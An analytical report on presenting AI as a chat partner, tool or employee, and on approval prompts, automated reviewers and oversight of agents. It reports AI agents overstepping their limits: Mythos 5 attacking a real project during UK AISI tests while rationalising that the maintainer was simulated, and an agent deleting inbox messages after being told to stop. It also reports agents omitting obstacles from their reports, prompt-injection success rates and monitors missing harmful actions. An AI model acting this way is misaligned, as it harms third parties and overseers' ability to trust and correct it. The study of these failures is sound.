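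OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. It doesn't give the starting levels, so a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 20 per cent to 30 per cent or from 60 per cent to 90 per cent.

These changes came about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The model had received the earlier messages in a conversation all along, so OpenAI could have trained and tested it on long conversations sooner, and the delay probably harmed some people. Missing evidence caused part of the delay. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that months-long conversations that include a mental health crisis are hard to collect, and that studying them can endanger vulnerable people. The study instead simulated crises from the chat histories of 22 consenting users. The chat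 form may have helped make it seem natural to test single messages, but cost and lack of data explain the choice at least as well.

### When an agent's answers and actions differ

A chatbot can do little except reply, so testing its replies covers most of its behavior. An AI agent also takes actions, and its replies may not reliably predict what it does.

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people outside the test. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Six of the institute's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compares what the model did with what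 it said when the researchers asked it about the same act.

On a long task, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, which the model continues from. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the affected software maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then let the model continue the task, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

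After about four additions, the model's answers usually described the act as harmful and outside the task. After 16 additions, the model still went ahead in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this comparison often went ahead in circumstances where their own answers described the act as harmful to real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not go ahead, but its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in a safety test, so it may behave differently in ordinary work.

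The experiment also weakens an argument for chat, that people can ask an AI for its reasons. Mythos 5 often justified the act by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In some answers it inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on.

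Reading the text that a model generates before it acts was more useful. The researchers write that they could not have understood the incident without that text. But depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it went ahead included explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Anthropic's own monitoring would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the faulty reasoning made the act look acceptable.

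Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training against harmful behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They couldn't confirm this because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, developers may have relied too much on a model's answers because answers were what mattered in a chatbot. That would be a designer effect, but showing it would require the companies' training records.

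Whatever the cause, most of these models would have passed a safety test made up only of questions. Tests of agents need to record what the agent does, and controls need to limit its actions as well as its words. Approval prompts try to limit actions by asking a person to allow or deny the next step. The institute also concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

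### Other ways to present a chatbot

So and colleagues want designers to choose how human an AI system seems instead of accepting the chat partner as the default. They suggest metaphors that draw attention to the machinery, such as a fire or a generator that shows how much energy the system uses. They also suggest exaggerating an AI's human qualities until people feel uneasy. For example, an AI presented as a company employee might clap loudly after every message to show how empty a chatbot's praise is.

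They haven't tested these ideas on users, and some seem poorly suited to the harm that worries them most. A picture of a generator would remind people that computing uses electricity, but it wouldn't warn someone that a chatbot had been agreeing with a false belief for three weeks. An unsettling interface might persuade some users to stop, but it might also drive away a person who has nobody else to talk to.

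Their general case for making chatbots slightly harder to use has better support. They cite research that found that showing people several answers to the same question made them rely on AI less. When the answers disagree, users can see which points need checking, which a permanent disclaimer cannot show them.

TalkTuner, a research prototype that So and colleagues also discuss, keeps the chat window and adds a dashboard beside it. Yida Chen and colleagues, who built it, trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activity to estimate the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that the model had inferred for its user. The dashboard shows these estimates as the conversation goes on, and the user can change them, which alters the replies. Someone who gets an oddly simple explanation might see that the model has inferred that they are a child, and correct it.

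No messaging app has such a panel, because friends don't display their assumptions about each other. In a small study, people liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased replies. The makers didn't design the dashboard to detect distress, and a person in the middle of a delusion might ignore a warning on it. Weilnhammer and colleagues propose a control that wouldn't depend on the user's attention. A classifier would track the risk after every exchange and, if it rose, have the next reply rewritten before the user saw it.

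## AI as a tool, from writing assistants to agents that ask permission

Many companies that adopted language models added AI to a program people already used, as one more command, instead of building a chatbot. In Gmail, for example, a user can describe an email and Google's Gemini model will draft it. In April 2025 Pete Koomen, a partner at the startup investor Y Combinator, made that feature the main example in his essay *AI Horseless Carriages*. He argued that most AI software was disappointing because its makers still built it the way they had built software before AI.

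### Gmail's hidden instructions

Koomen asked Gmail to draft an email telling his boss that he would not be in that day because his daughter had flu. The draft was accurate but long and formal. The email he would have written was shorter than his request, so the feature took him longer than writing it himself. He compared using it to "managing an underperforming employee".

Koomen blamed the model's instructions, not the model. Developers usually divide the text they send to a language model into a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and goes with every request, and a user prompt, which contains whatever the person types. Google keeps Gmail's system prompt secret, so Koomen guessed that it included instructions to use a businesslike tone. He then wrote his own, describing himself as a busy father and programmer who prefers one-line emails. With these instructions,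 a small OpenAI model turned the same request into "Garry, my daughter has the flu. I can't come in today."

Koomen thinks AI developers needlessly copied the division of labour between developers and users from older software. Writing a program was hard, so developers decided how it behaved in general and users supplied the details of each case. The system prompt and the user prompt split the work the same way, although anyone who can explain a job in plain words can write a system prompt. He wants most AI apps to let people write and edit their own system prompts. Developers would provide templates, screens for reviewing the results, and the tools an agent uses to act. He would put the safety limits in those tools, because code enforces limits more reliably than written instructions do.

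*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

Edison's successful imitation of gas lighting is a counterexample to Koomen's claim that the first tools built with a new technology "inevitably fail" because they mimic the old way of doing things. Koomen's case against Gmail is stronger because a workable alternative existed, as ChatGPT had let people save standing instructions since 2023. But Google also had ordinary reasons to use one prompt for everybody. It can test a single prompt, change it for all users when it replaces the model, and keep it secret from competitors. Only Google's internal records could show whether the Gmail team considered an editable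 prompt.

Koomen admits that his own prompt would not save much time either, because a one-line email takes about as long to request as to write. He would rather have an assistant that reads incoming mail, labels and archives it, and drafts replies. He thinks the Gmail team missed this because it was adding AI to a program designed for people who do the work themselves. The team may also have started with drafts because a bad draft does little harm, whereas an assistant that archives the wrong message could make somebody miss a deadline.

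Elias Torres, whose company sells AI agents, accepted Koomen's complaint about Gmail but not his remedy. At Torres's previous company, Drift, 200 employees looked after thousands of customers by following templates and brand guidelines. Torres (2025), in *Why I'm Not Building Horseless Carriages*, concludes that most people want better results, not more control. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The two men also have different users in mind, since Koomen is writing to his own boss and Torres's customers are companies that want every message to sound alike. For people who don't want to write instructions, Koomen suggests that Gemini could draft them from the user's old emails, and the user would only have to correct them.

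### Shneiderman and Maes

Long before language models, computer scientists argued over how much control users should keep. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology debated the question at two conferences, and a magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for systems in which people point at objects on a screen and see quick, reversible results. He showed a program that plotted films by year and popularity and let people narrow the selection with sliders. Maes wanted software that learned a person's interests and acted on them unasked. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. Its owner could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, go no lower than $9 and spend up to two months trying to sell it.

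Shneiderman said that the idea of an intelligent agent "limits the imagination of the designer". He thought people who set out to build a clever agent forgot to let users see and change what it was doing. His evidence was an AI researcher's story about planning systems. The designers had left the settings out of the interface, and users immediately asked to adjust them.

Maes replied that an agent also needs a good interface, and agreed that users must be able to understand and bypass the agent. She had chosen tasks in which mistakes would do little harm, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. If an agent suggested the wrong web page, the user lost a few seconds. Today's agents can delete files and spend money, so they don't meet the conditions under which she defended delegation.

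Shneiderman later proposed four metaphors for AI that keep a person in charge. His book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) pairs each with a metaphor he thinks designers should be wary of. The examples below come from his lecture slides.

| Shneiderman's metaphor | What the person does | Examples | Contrasting metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supertool | Uses AI through visible controls | Financial data terminal, digital camera | Intelligent agent |
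| Tele-bot | Operates a machine from a distance | Mars rover, surgical robot | Teammate |
| Active appliance | Sets a machine that then does a fixed job | Thermostat, rice cooker, pacemaker | Social robot |
| Control centre | Supervises many automatic systems | Hospital control room | Assisted autonomy |

These metaphors imply very different amounts of human attention. A surgeon guides every movement of a surgical robot, but nobody approves each pulse of a pacemaker. Presenting AI as a tool therefore doesn't require a person to approve every step. The debate over AI as a tool is also unsettled. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, treats AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, provided people keep the final authority.

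### How an approval prompt works

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The software around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. An approval prompt pauses the loop before the action happens. The user sees the proposed command and can usually allow it once, allow all similar commands in future, or refuse. After a refusal, the agent normally looks for another way to do the job. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

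*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that systems with a fixed list of choices often imitate the older permission screens on phones, with options such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". Those screens were already a weak safeguard. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research finding that few people pay attention to or understand the permissions an app requests during installation, and that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when they look like familiar boilerplate.

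An agent's request is also harder to judge. When a word processor shows a prompt about discarding changes, the user knows why, having just tried to close the document. An agent's approval prompt concerns a step the user did not choose, in a task the user may not have been watching.

The command an agent asks to run may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information, with some reports involving both.

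Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. Suppose an agent asks to read a customer list, then to save a summary in a project folder, and an hour later to publish the folder. Each request looks reasonable, and the last may not mention customers, but someone who approves all three has published the customers' details.

### Why the arithmetic fails

Approval prompts suit a tool that one person uses, one action at a time, with full attention. If an agent makes 400 requests a day and a person needs 20 seconds to read and judge each one, reviewing them takes about 2.2 hours. Someone supervising 20 such agents would need about 44 hours to review each day's requests. To answer all 8,000 in an eight-hour working day, that person would have to make a decision every 3.6 seconds without a break.

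People can answer faster than this, but they make mistakes. In Yan's study, 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds on each. At that speed, answering 20 agents would still take nearly 18 hours a day. This group blocked about 60 per cent of the seven actions. Some of the actions they allowed may have been welcome, since 30 of 34 people let the assistant ring the airport to confirm their flight. But 12 of 34 let it read private messages.

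People also don't always review with the same care through the day. As approval fatigue sets in, they gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. An agent's approval record may therefore suggest growing trust when its user was only in a hurry.

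### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, so they were willing to object when they had something they could judge.

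To test whether people would notice danger, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Because the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, the result probably understates how careful real users are. The lower stakes do not explain the decline as easily, because they were the same throughout the session.

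Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026 nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a less worrying side of this change. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

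That is plausible for software, where a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. However, the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic found that users interrupted to supply missing information or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Such a count doesn't distinguish impatient users from vigilant ones. The experienced users may also have been giving the agent harder work that needed more correction.

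### Asking less often

If attention runs out, a system that asks about everything may protect people less than one that asks about a few things. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explores this with a model of a tiring reviewer, not an experiment on people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of an agent's 200 actions are dangerous. A reviewer who has to check all 200 might catch only one of the ten. If the software asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, and these include eight of the dangerous ones, an alert reviewer who catches half would stop four. The gain may be smaller in practice, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17 per cent even when they were fresh.

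One way developers have tried to reduce the number of prompts is to use a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where an agent can act without asking because it can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. In the example above, 400 requests would become 64 and take about 21 minutes, but 20 agents would still need about seven hours of a person's day. Sandboxes also need careful setup, and an agent that has to use the network can't stay entirely inside one.

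Some products, such as the coding agent Devin, ask people to approve a plan instead of each step. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that Claude Code's users read plans more carefully than commands. A plan is closer to what they asked for, and they have only one to review. But the agent may improvise if it meets an obstacle the plan didn't mention.

Yan found that standing rules, which seem to offer the same advantage, did not work well. Some participants set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67 per cent of the requests that went beyond their instructions, compared with 40 per cent among people who answered every prompt. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected,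 although Yan did not test this. The comparison is also imperfect because some people in the rules group joined later and were not randomly assigned. Still, the result supports part of Torres's objection to Koomen, because most people put off the decision even when they had an easy way to write lasting instructions.

### An automatic reviewer

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which software approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Claude Code can read files and edit those within the project immediately, since the user can review and undo the edits. A second AI model compares each riskier action with what the user asked for. It does not see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but false justification can't influence it. That matters because the models in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment often produced invalid arguments for carrying on. If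 the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In an early test described in Anthropic's engineering post, auto mode blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. But it missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Usually its reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite their history.

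Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. Adding the testers' judgement would have helped very little, because they refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11 per cent of dangerous commands still get through.

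His greater worry is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file for an agent to follow. Koomen had expected people to look back and laugh at this concern. In a 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, such attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran without approval checks, and 6 per cent of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Those models resisted all but about 0.1 per cent of attacks even without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well auto mode would protect a weaker model.

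On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. It also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Did the familiar prompt hold developers back?

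Approval prompts probably didn't keep developers from thinking of alternatives. Claude Code had a sandbox and a way to skip permission checks before auto mode. A reviewer that reads commands in context also needs a capable, cheap model. Asking the user was a cautious default for a new product. That default stayed because a company needs evidence that a replacement is at least as safe before it removes a safeguard, and Anthropic says it spent several months gathering that evidence.

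The effect on users is easier to see, because people accepted requests out of habit, much as they do with older dialogs. But none of these studies compared the familiar dialog with another way of showing the same request. The number of requests might have tired people whatever the screen looked like, which is one reason to design oversight screens around the supervisor's whole task.

Regulators could lock in the permission prompt by requiring it. Anthropic warned in February that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic would sell more if agents worked uninterrupted, but the evidence supports this claim. American brake standards caused a similar problem by requiring a foot control when the aim was to ensure that cars could stop. Anthropic's proposed alternative, that a person be in a position to monitor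 and intervene, is closer to the aim of oversight but harder for an inspector to check.

### Responsibility for a tool

The best argument for presenting AI as a tool is that somebody is clearly responsible for using it. This was Shneiderman's main argument in 1997, and Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents. In *Human-Centered AI*, his Issues in Science and Technology essay looking back on the debate, Shneiderman repeats that people must be able to anticipate what automation will do, because they, not the machines, are responsible for it.

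Even with a simple tool, people can disagree about who is to blame when something goes wrong. During one of the debates, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and most came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in the middle of the picture, which was often the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman thought he shared the blame, for not explaining this, with the photographer and the manufacturer, whose design gave no warning.

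An approval prompt appears to settle such questions by recording that a named person said yes, and a company could point to that record after an accident. In Yan's study, people had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules. But it would be unfair to put all the blame on someone who had a few seconds to judge an unfamiliar command, particularly if the company knew that users approved 97 per cent of requests. Shneiderman wants AI systems to keep activity logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can see what the system did as well as who consented.

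Automatic approval makes responsibility less clear because the company's software now makes decisions that users used to make. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the user had chosen "Needs approval". Users could not turn this off without blocking the tool. Nobody can reasonably hold users responsible for a decision they didn't know the software was making. Presenting an agent as an employee complicates accountability further. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

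## AI as an employee, 2024 to 2026

When a company presents an AI agent as a tool, the obvious person to ask about a mistake is whoever used it. Some companies now give agents a name, a manager and a place on the organisation chart, which makes it less clear who should have caught a mistake.

### Lattice's digital workers

On 9 July 2024 Lattice, an American company that sells software to human resources (HR) departments, announced that its customers would be able to create employee records for AI agents. Its chief executive, Sarah Franklin, called the agents "digital workers". In *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way*, Franklin (2024) promised that they would be trained by customers and given goals, performance measures, suitable access to computer systems and a manager, "just as any person would be". A screenshot showed an agent called Piper on an organisation chart.

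Lattice dropped the plan three days later. *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan* (Rogelberg, 2024) quotes a manager at another AI company who had written that treating agents as employees "disrespects the humanity of your real employees". Lattice had laid off 15 per cent of its staff the year before.

In August Franklin described the decision as a pause and said people had misunderstood the feature. Agents would have had a separate type of record and a different colour on the chart, so that everyone could see what each agent was for and which person was in charge of it. In HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains 'big misunderstanding' over AI rollout* (2024), she also said that Lattice had reused existing HR processes instead of "reinventing a wheel". HR departments already knew how to bring strangers into a company, train them, set their goals and make sure they kept its secrets when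 they left.

Few makers have explained as plainly as Franklin did why they copied an older form. Her reason was economy, which may also have been Daimler's reason for buying a carriage body. The choice also suited Lattice's business, since its customers were HR departments and she wanted them to oversee AI.

### Agents on organisation charts

Other companies continued to use the idea of AI as an employee. Every's *What Happens When AI Joins the Org Chart* lists Google, Microsoft and IBM among the firms developing "AI coworkers". *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) reports that the American bank BNY launched its first "digital employee" in 2025.

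The best figures come from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance. Twenty-three per cent said their company listed AI agents on an organisation chart or a "work chart", which can show people and software side by side. Thirty-one per cent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. A research firm recruited the managers from its network of experts, so the figures may not hold for companies in general.

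Some companies also describe AI as both a tool and a teammate. Among managers whose firms listed agents on a chart, 76 per cent said the firm presented AI as a tool and 51 per cent as a teammate.

Wiles and colleagues invent an example of such an agent, called Heath Ledger. It belongs to a finance department, has a job title and monthly performance reviews, and receives messages from staff through a shared inbox. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and drafts a memo recommending payment or refusal. It can schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run, but a human manager has to sign before any money leaves. Such agents often use the same technology as an agent that one person operates, but the company has given them a standing role.

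### Controls that carry over

Companies that treat AI agents as employees borrow the controls they use on staff, including a named identity, access rights, a manager, performance reviews and status reports. Controls that limit what a worker can do should work about as well on an agent as on a person, but those that rely on people wanting to keep their jobs or reputations will not.

Least access means giving people only the permissions that their work requires. The agent Heath Ledger needs to read invoices and purchase orders, but not the payroll. If a fraudster hid instructions in an invoice telling the agent to send out everyone's salary details, it could not comply, because it would have no access to the payroll. Computer administrators have restricted programs in this way for decades, so a company can use this control without calling the agent an employee.

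Separation of duties requires at least two people to take part in a risky transaction. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 because it lacked this control. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, also ran the office that settled his trades, which let him hide losses of more than £800 million. The risk of prison did not stop him, but an independent settlement office probably would have. The essay *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* compares delegating to an AI agent with delegating to people. The rule that the AI agent Heath Ledger cannot release a payment provides the same kind of protection, whatever causes the agent to recommend a bad one.

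An audit trail records which account did what, and when. It can be more complete for an AI agent than for a person, because the surrounding software can log every file the agent opens and every command it runs. But the log is of little use if the agent works under its manager's login, or if twenty copies share one account.

The agent's name is not enough to identify it either. Employee records are designed for jobs held by the same person from month to month, but a supplier can replace the model behind Heath Ledger overnight. The log therefore also needs to include the model's version and instructions.

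### Where the comparison fails

A performance review gives a manager information and gives the employee a reason to do better, but a review of an AI agent provides only the information. One manager told Wiles and colleagues, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI". A company can correct an agent or switch it off, but that prospect gives the agent no reason to take more care.

The finance department could replace the review with a test. Each time the model or its instructions changed, it could run the agent on 200 old invoices with known errors and count how many of the errors it caught. Nobody would ask a clerk to do that every month, so a firm that copies its staff reviews may not think of it.

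Companies can also create agents much faster than they can hire people. The cruise line Virgin Voyages went from 50 agents to more than 1,500 in four months, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*. Reviewing 1,500 agents for half an hour each per month would take 750 hours, or nearly five people working full time.

Copies of an agent also tend to make the same mistakes. A clerk who reads 3/4 as 3 April when the supplier meant 4 March delays payments in one office, but an agent copied to forty offices may delay them in all forty. But one correction can then fix every copy.

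Separating duties is also less effective when the checkers make the same errors. Suppose a clerk misses 5 per cent of faulty invoices and a second clerk, working independently, also misses 5 per cent. Together they let through one faulty invoice in 400. If the second checker is a copy of the first, it might miss 80 per cent of the faulty invoices the first one missed, and one in 25 would get through. The *Organizing Intelligence Research Primer* lists the "risk of a monoculture" among the difficulties of using AI for strategic decisions. An agent's work therefore needs a check by a person or by a system that fails in different ways. Models from different suppliers may still share some faults if their makers trained them on similar text.

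### Reports that leave out obstacles

Managers rely on employees to report problems as well as finished work. Agents usually end a task with a similar report, but it can be incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the Astra and Sol models released in November, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops work, such as a missing file.

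If an agent leaves an obstacle out of its report, the omission is hard to notice because the rest may be correct. Suppose a manager asks an agent to total twelve monthly sales files of about £100,000 each, and the March file is missing. If the agent adds up the other eleven and reports the result as the year's total, the figure will be about £100,000 too low. An employee might also hide the gap, but would have to worry about being caught.

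A company can instruct its agents to mention every obstacle, but the model may still leave some out. The software around the model can list failed steps more reliably. For example, if an agent asked for twelve files and opened only eleven, the list would show this even if the model didn't mention it. The list would still miss some problems, such as an agent opening a file and then guessing at a figure it can't interpret.

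### Identical documents with three different authors

Wiles, who teaches at Boston University, and three Boston Consulting Group (BCG) researchers also tested whether the word "employee" changes how well managers check an agent's work. The figures below come from their draft of 13 March 2026, which they marked as preliminary. They published a revised version in July, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same main result for that version, a fall of about 16 per cent in error detection among some managers.

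About a week after the survey, the researchers gave the managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. The researchers randomly divided the managers into three groups and told the first that the manager had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. They told the second group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisation chart. They told the third group that the author was Alex, a human employee in the same position. Of the 857 managers who finished, 813 passed an attention check.

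The main measure of accuracy, F1, combines the share of errors that a manager caught (*R*) with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors (*P*). The formula is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A manager who caught 40 per cent of the errors and was right in 80 per cent of the flags would score 0.53.

In the whole sample, presenting the author as an AI employee rather than a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The results differed among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on a chart. The table shows the average for managers who believed they had used an AI tool and the change, in percentage points, for those who read about ALEX-3.

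| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | Change with AI employee | Firms with agents on charts: AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1, out of 100) | 48 | −0.4 | 44 | −6.9 |
| Asked for another reviewer when it could cost them | 46% | +2.6 | 50% | +22.1 |
| Responsibility the manager accepted | 59% | −1.7 | 51% | −9.3 |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 14% | +3.2 | 19% | +8.4 |

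The 16 per cent figure is the 6.9-point fall as a proportion of 44. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have used a tool feel like the author of the result, whereas those with an AI employee feel like the supervisor of someone else's work. In an interview with Human Resources Director, Wiles compared this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and then believing that Steve had made the mistake.

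Nearly every manager asked for another reviewer when it was free, so the researchers added a reward and a penalty. Managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. In firms with AI agents on their organization charts, the managers who read about ALEX-3 made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often. They had checked badly, so asking for help was usually the right choice. A company would still have to pay for the second reviewer.

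A result that appears only in a subgroup needs caution, because a study with enough subgroups will often find an effect in one of them by chance. If 23 per cent of the 813 managers worked in firms with agents on charts, each description had only about 60 of these managers. The evidence on responsibility is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because the difference between the two kinds of firm was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. In the finding's favour, the researchers had a reason to expect the effect where the idea of an AI employee was already familiar, and they did not find the same pattern when they split the sample by daily use of AI, by technology firms or by company size.

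The descriptions also differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started" using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, a period that might have suggested a good record. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in firms with agents on charts checked his work no less accurately than a tool's. Length of service is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it may have mattered more for software.

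The researchers could randomly assign the description but not the kind of firm a manager worked for. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding an agent to a company's organization chart makes its managers worse reviewers. Firms that already list agents on their charts are larger on average, and the managers from them were less senior, so differences other than the chart may explain why the label affected them.

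Checking was poor however the AI was described. Even managers who believed they had used a tool, rather than an AI employee, caught only about 41 per cent of the errors.

### How others reported the result

Later accounts made the finding sound stronger. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by Wiles's co-authors at the firm and a colleague. It states that, in a study of more than 1,200 managers, participants identified 18 per cent fewer errors, but mentions neither the null result nor the subgroup. Roughly 1,200 managers took the survey, but the researchers analysed the reviews of only 813. IA Magazine's *Why AI Belongs on Your Org Chart, Not in Your Tech Stack* repeats the 18 per cent figure, as do Ferrazzi and Smith, who also say the comparison was with a chatbot.

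The 18 per cent may come from a different measure. In the March draft, managers in firms with agents on charts caught 37 per cent of the errors in a tool's work and about 30 per cent of those in ALEX-3's, a relative fall of roughly 19 per cent.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also leaves out the null result. She writes that managers in the AI employee group worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how their companies would use AI, but in the March draft the experiment had no significant effect on worry about jobs. The survey did link the employee frame to job worries and low trust, but only as a correlation between what managers said about their leaders and what they said about themselves.

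*Human Resources Director* and Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, both explain that the label barely affected most managers. But Krass also writes that managers checked most carefully when they believed a person had done the work. The March draft doesn't support this for the sample as a whole, where average accuracy was almost identical for a human's work and a tool's work.

### The case for a teammate

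The main argument for treating an agent as a colleague is that people already know how to supervise colleagues. Ferrazzi and Smith, who advise companies on teamwork, think people see agents in one of five ways: as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert. Someone who treats an agent as an intern explains the background, inspects the work closely and hands over more responsibility as the agent proves reliable. A company that treats it as a service provider specifies the results, the limits and the cases that must come back to a person. When an agent works alone for hours, these roles guide its supervisor better than the idea of a tool, which suggests that someone is using it the whole time.

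Their argument also counts against a fixed job title, because an organisation chart shows an agent in only one role. They point out that the same agent may need as much supervision as an intern on an unfamiliar task, but deserve to be listened to like an expert on a large set of data.

In a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, AI helped commercial staff think more like technical staff, and technical staff think more like commercial staff. It also helped less experienced people do work closer to that of experienced colleagues. This is evidence that AI can do some of what a knowledgeable teammate does, but the account of the experiment doesn't suggest that calling it a teammate produced the gain.

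Listing agents on an organisation chart can also make supervision easier, because staff can see which agents exist and whom to ask about them. Franklin defended the Lattice feature on these grounds. BNY's head of engineering says its digital employees go through onboarding and continuous monitoring, while its people stay accountable for the work. Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of Wiles's co-authors, told Rogelberg that he did not oppose putting AI on organisation charts, as long as companies expected people's behaviour to change and managed it. Wiles wants every agent to have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. A company could record that owner equally well in a list of its software, but more people probably look at the chart.

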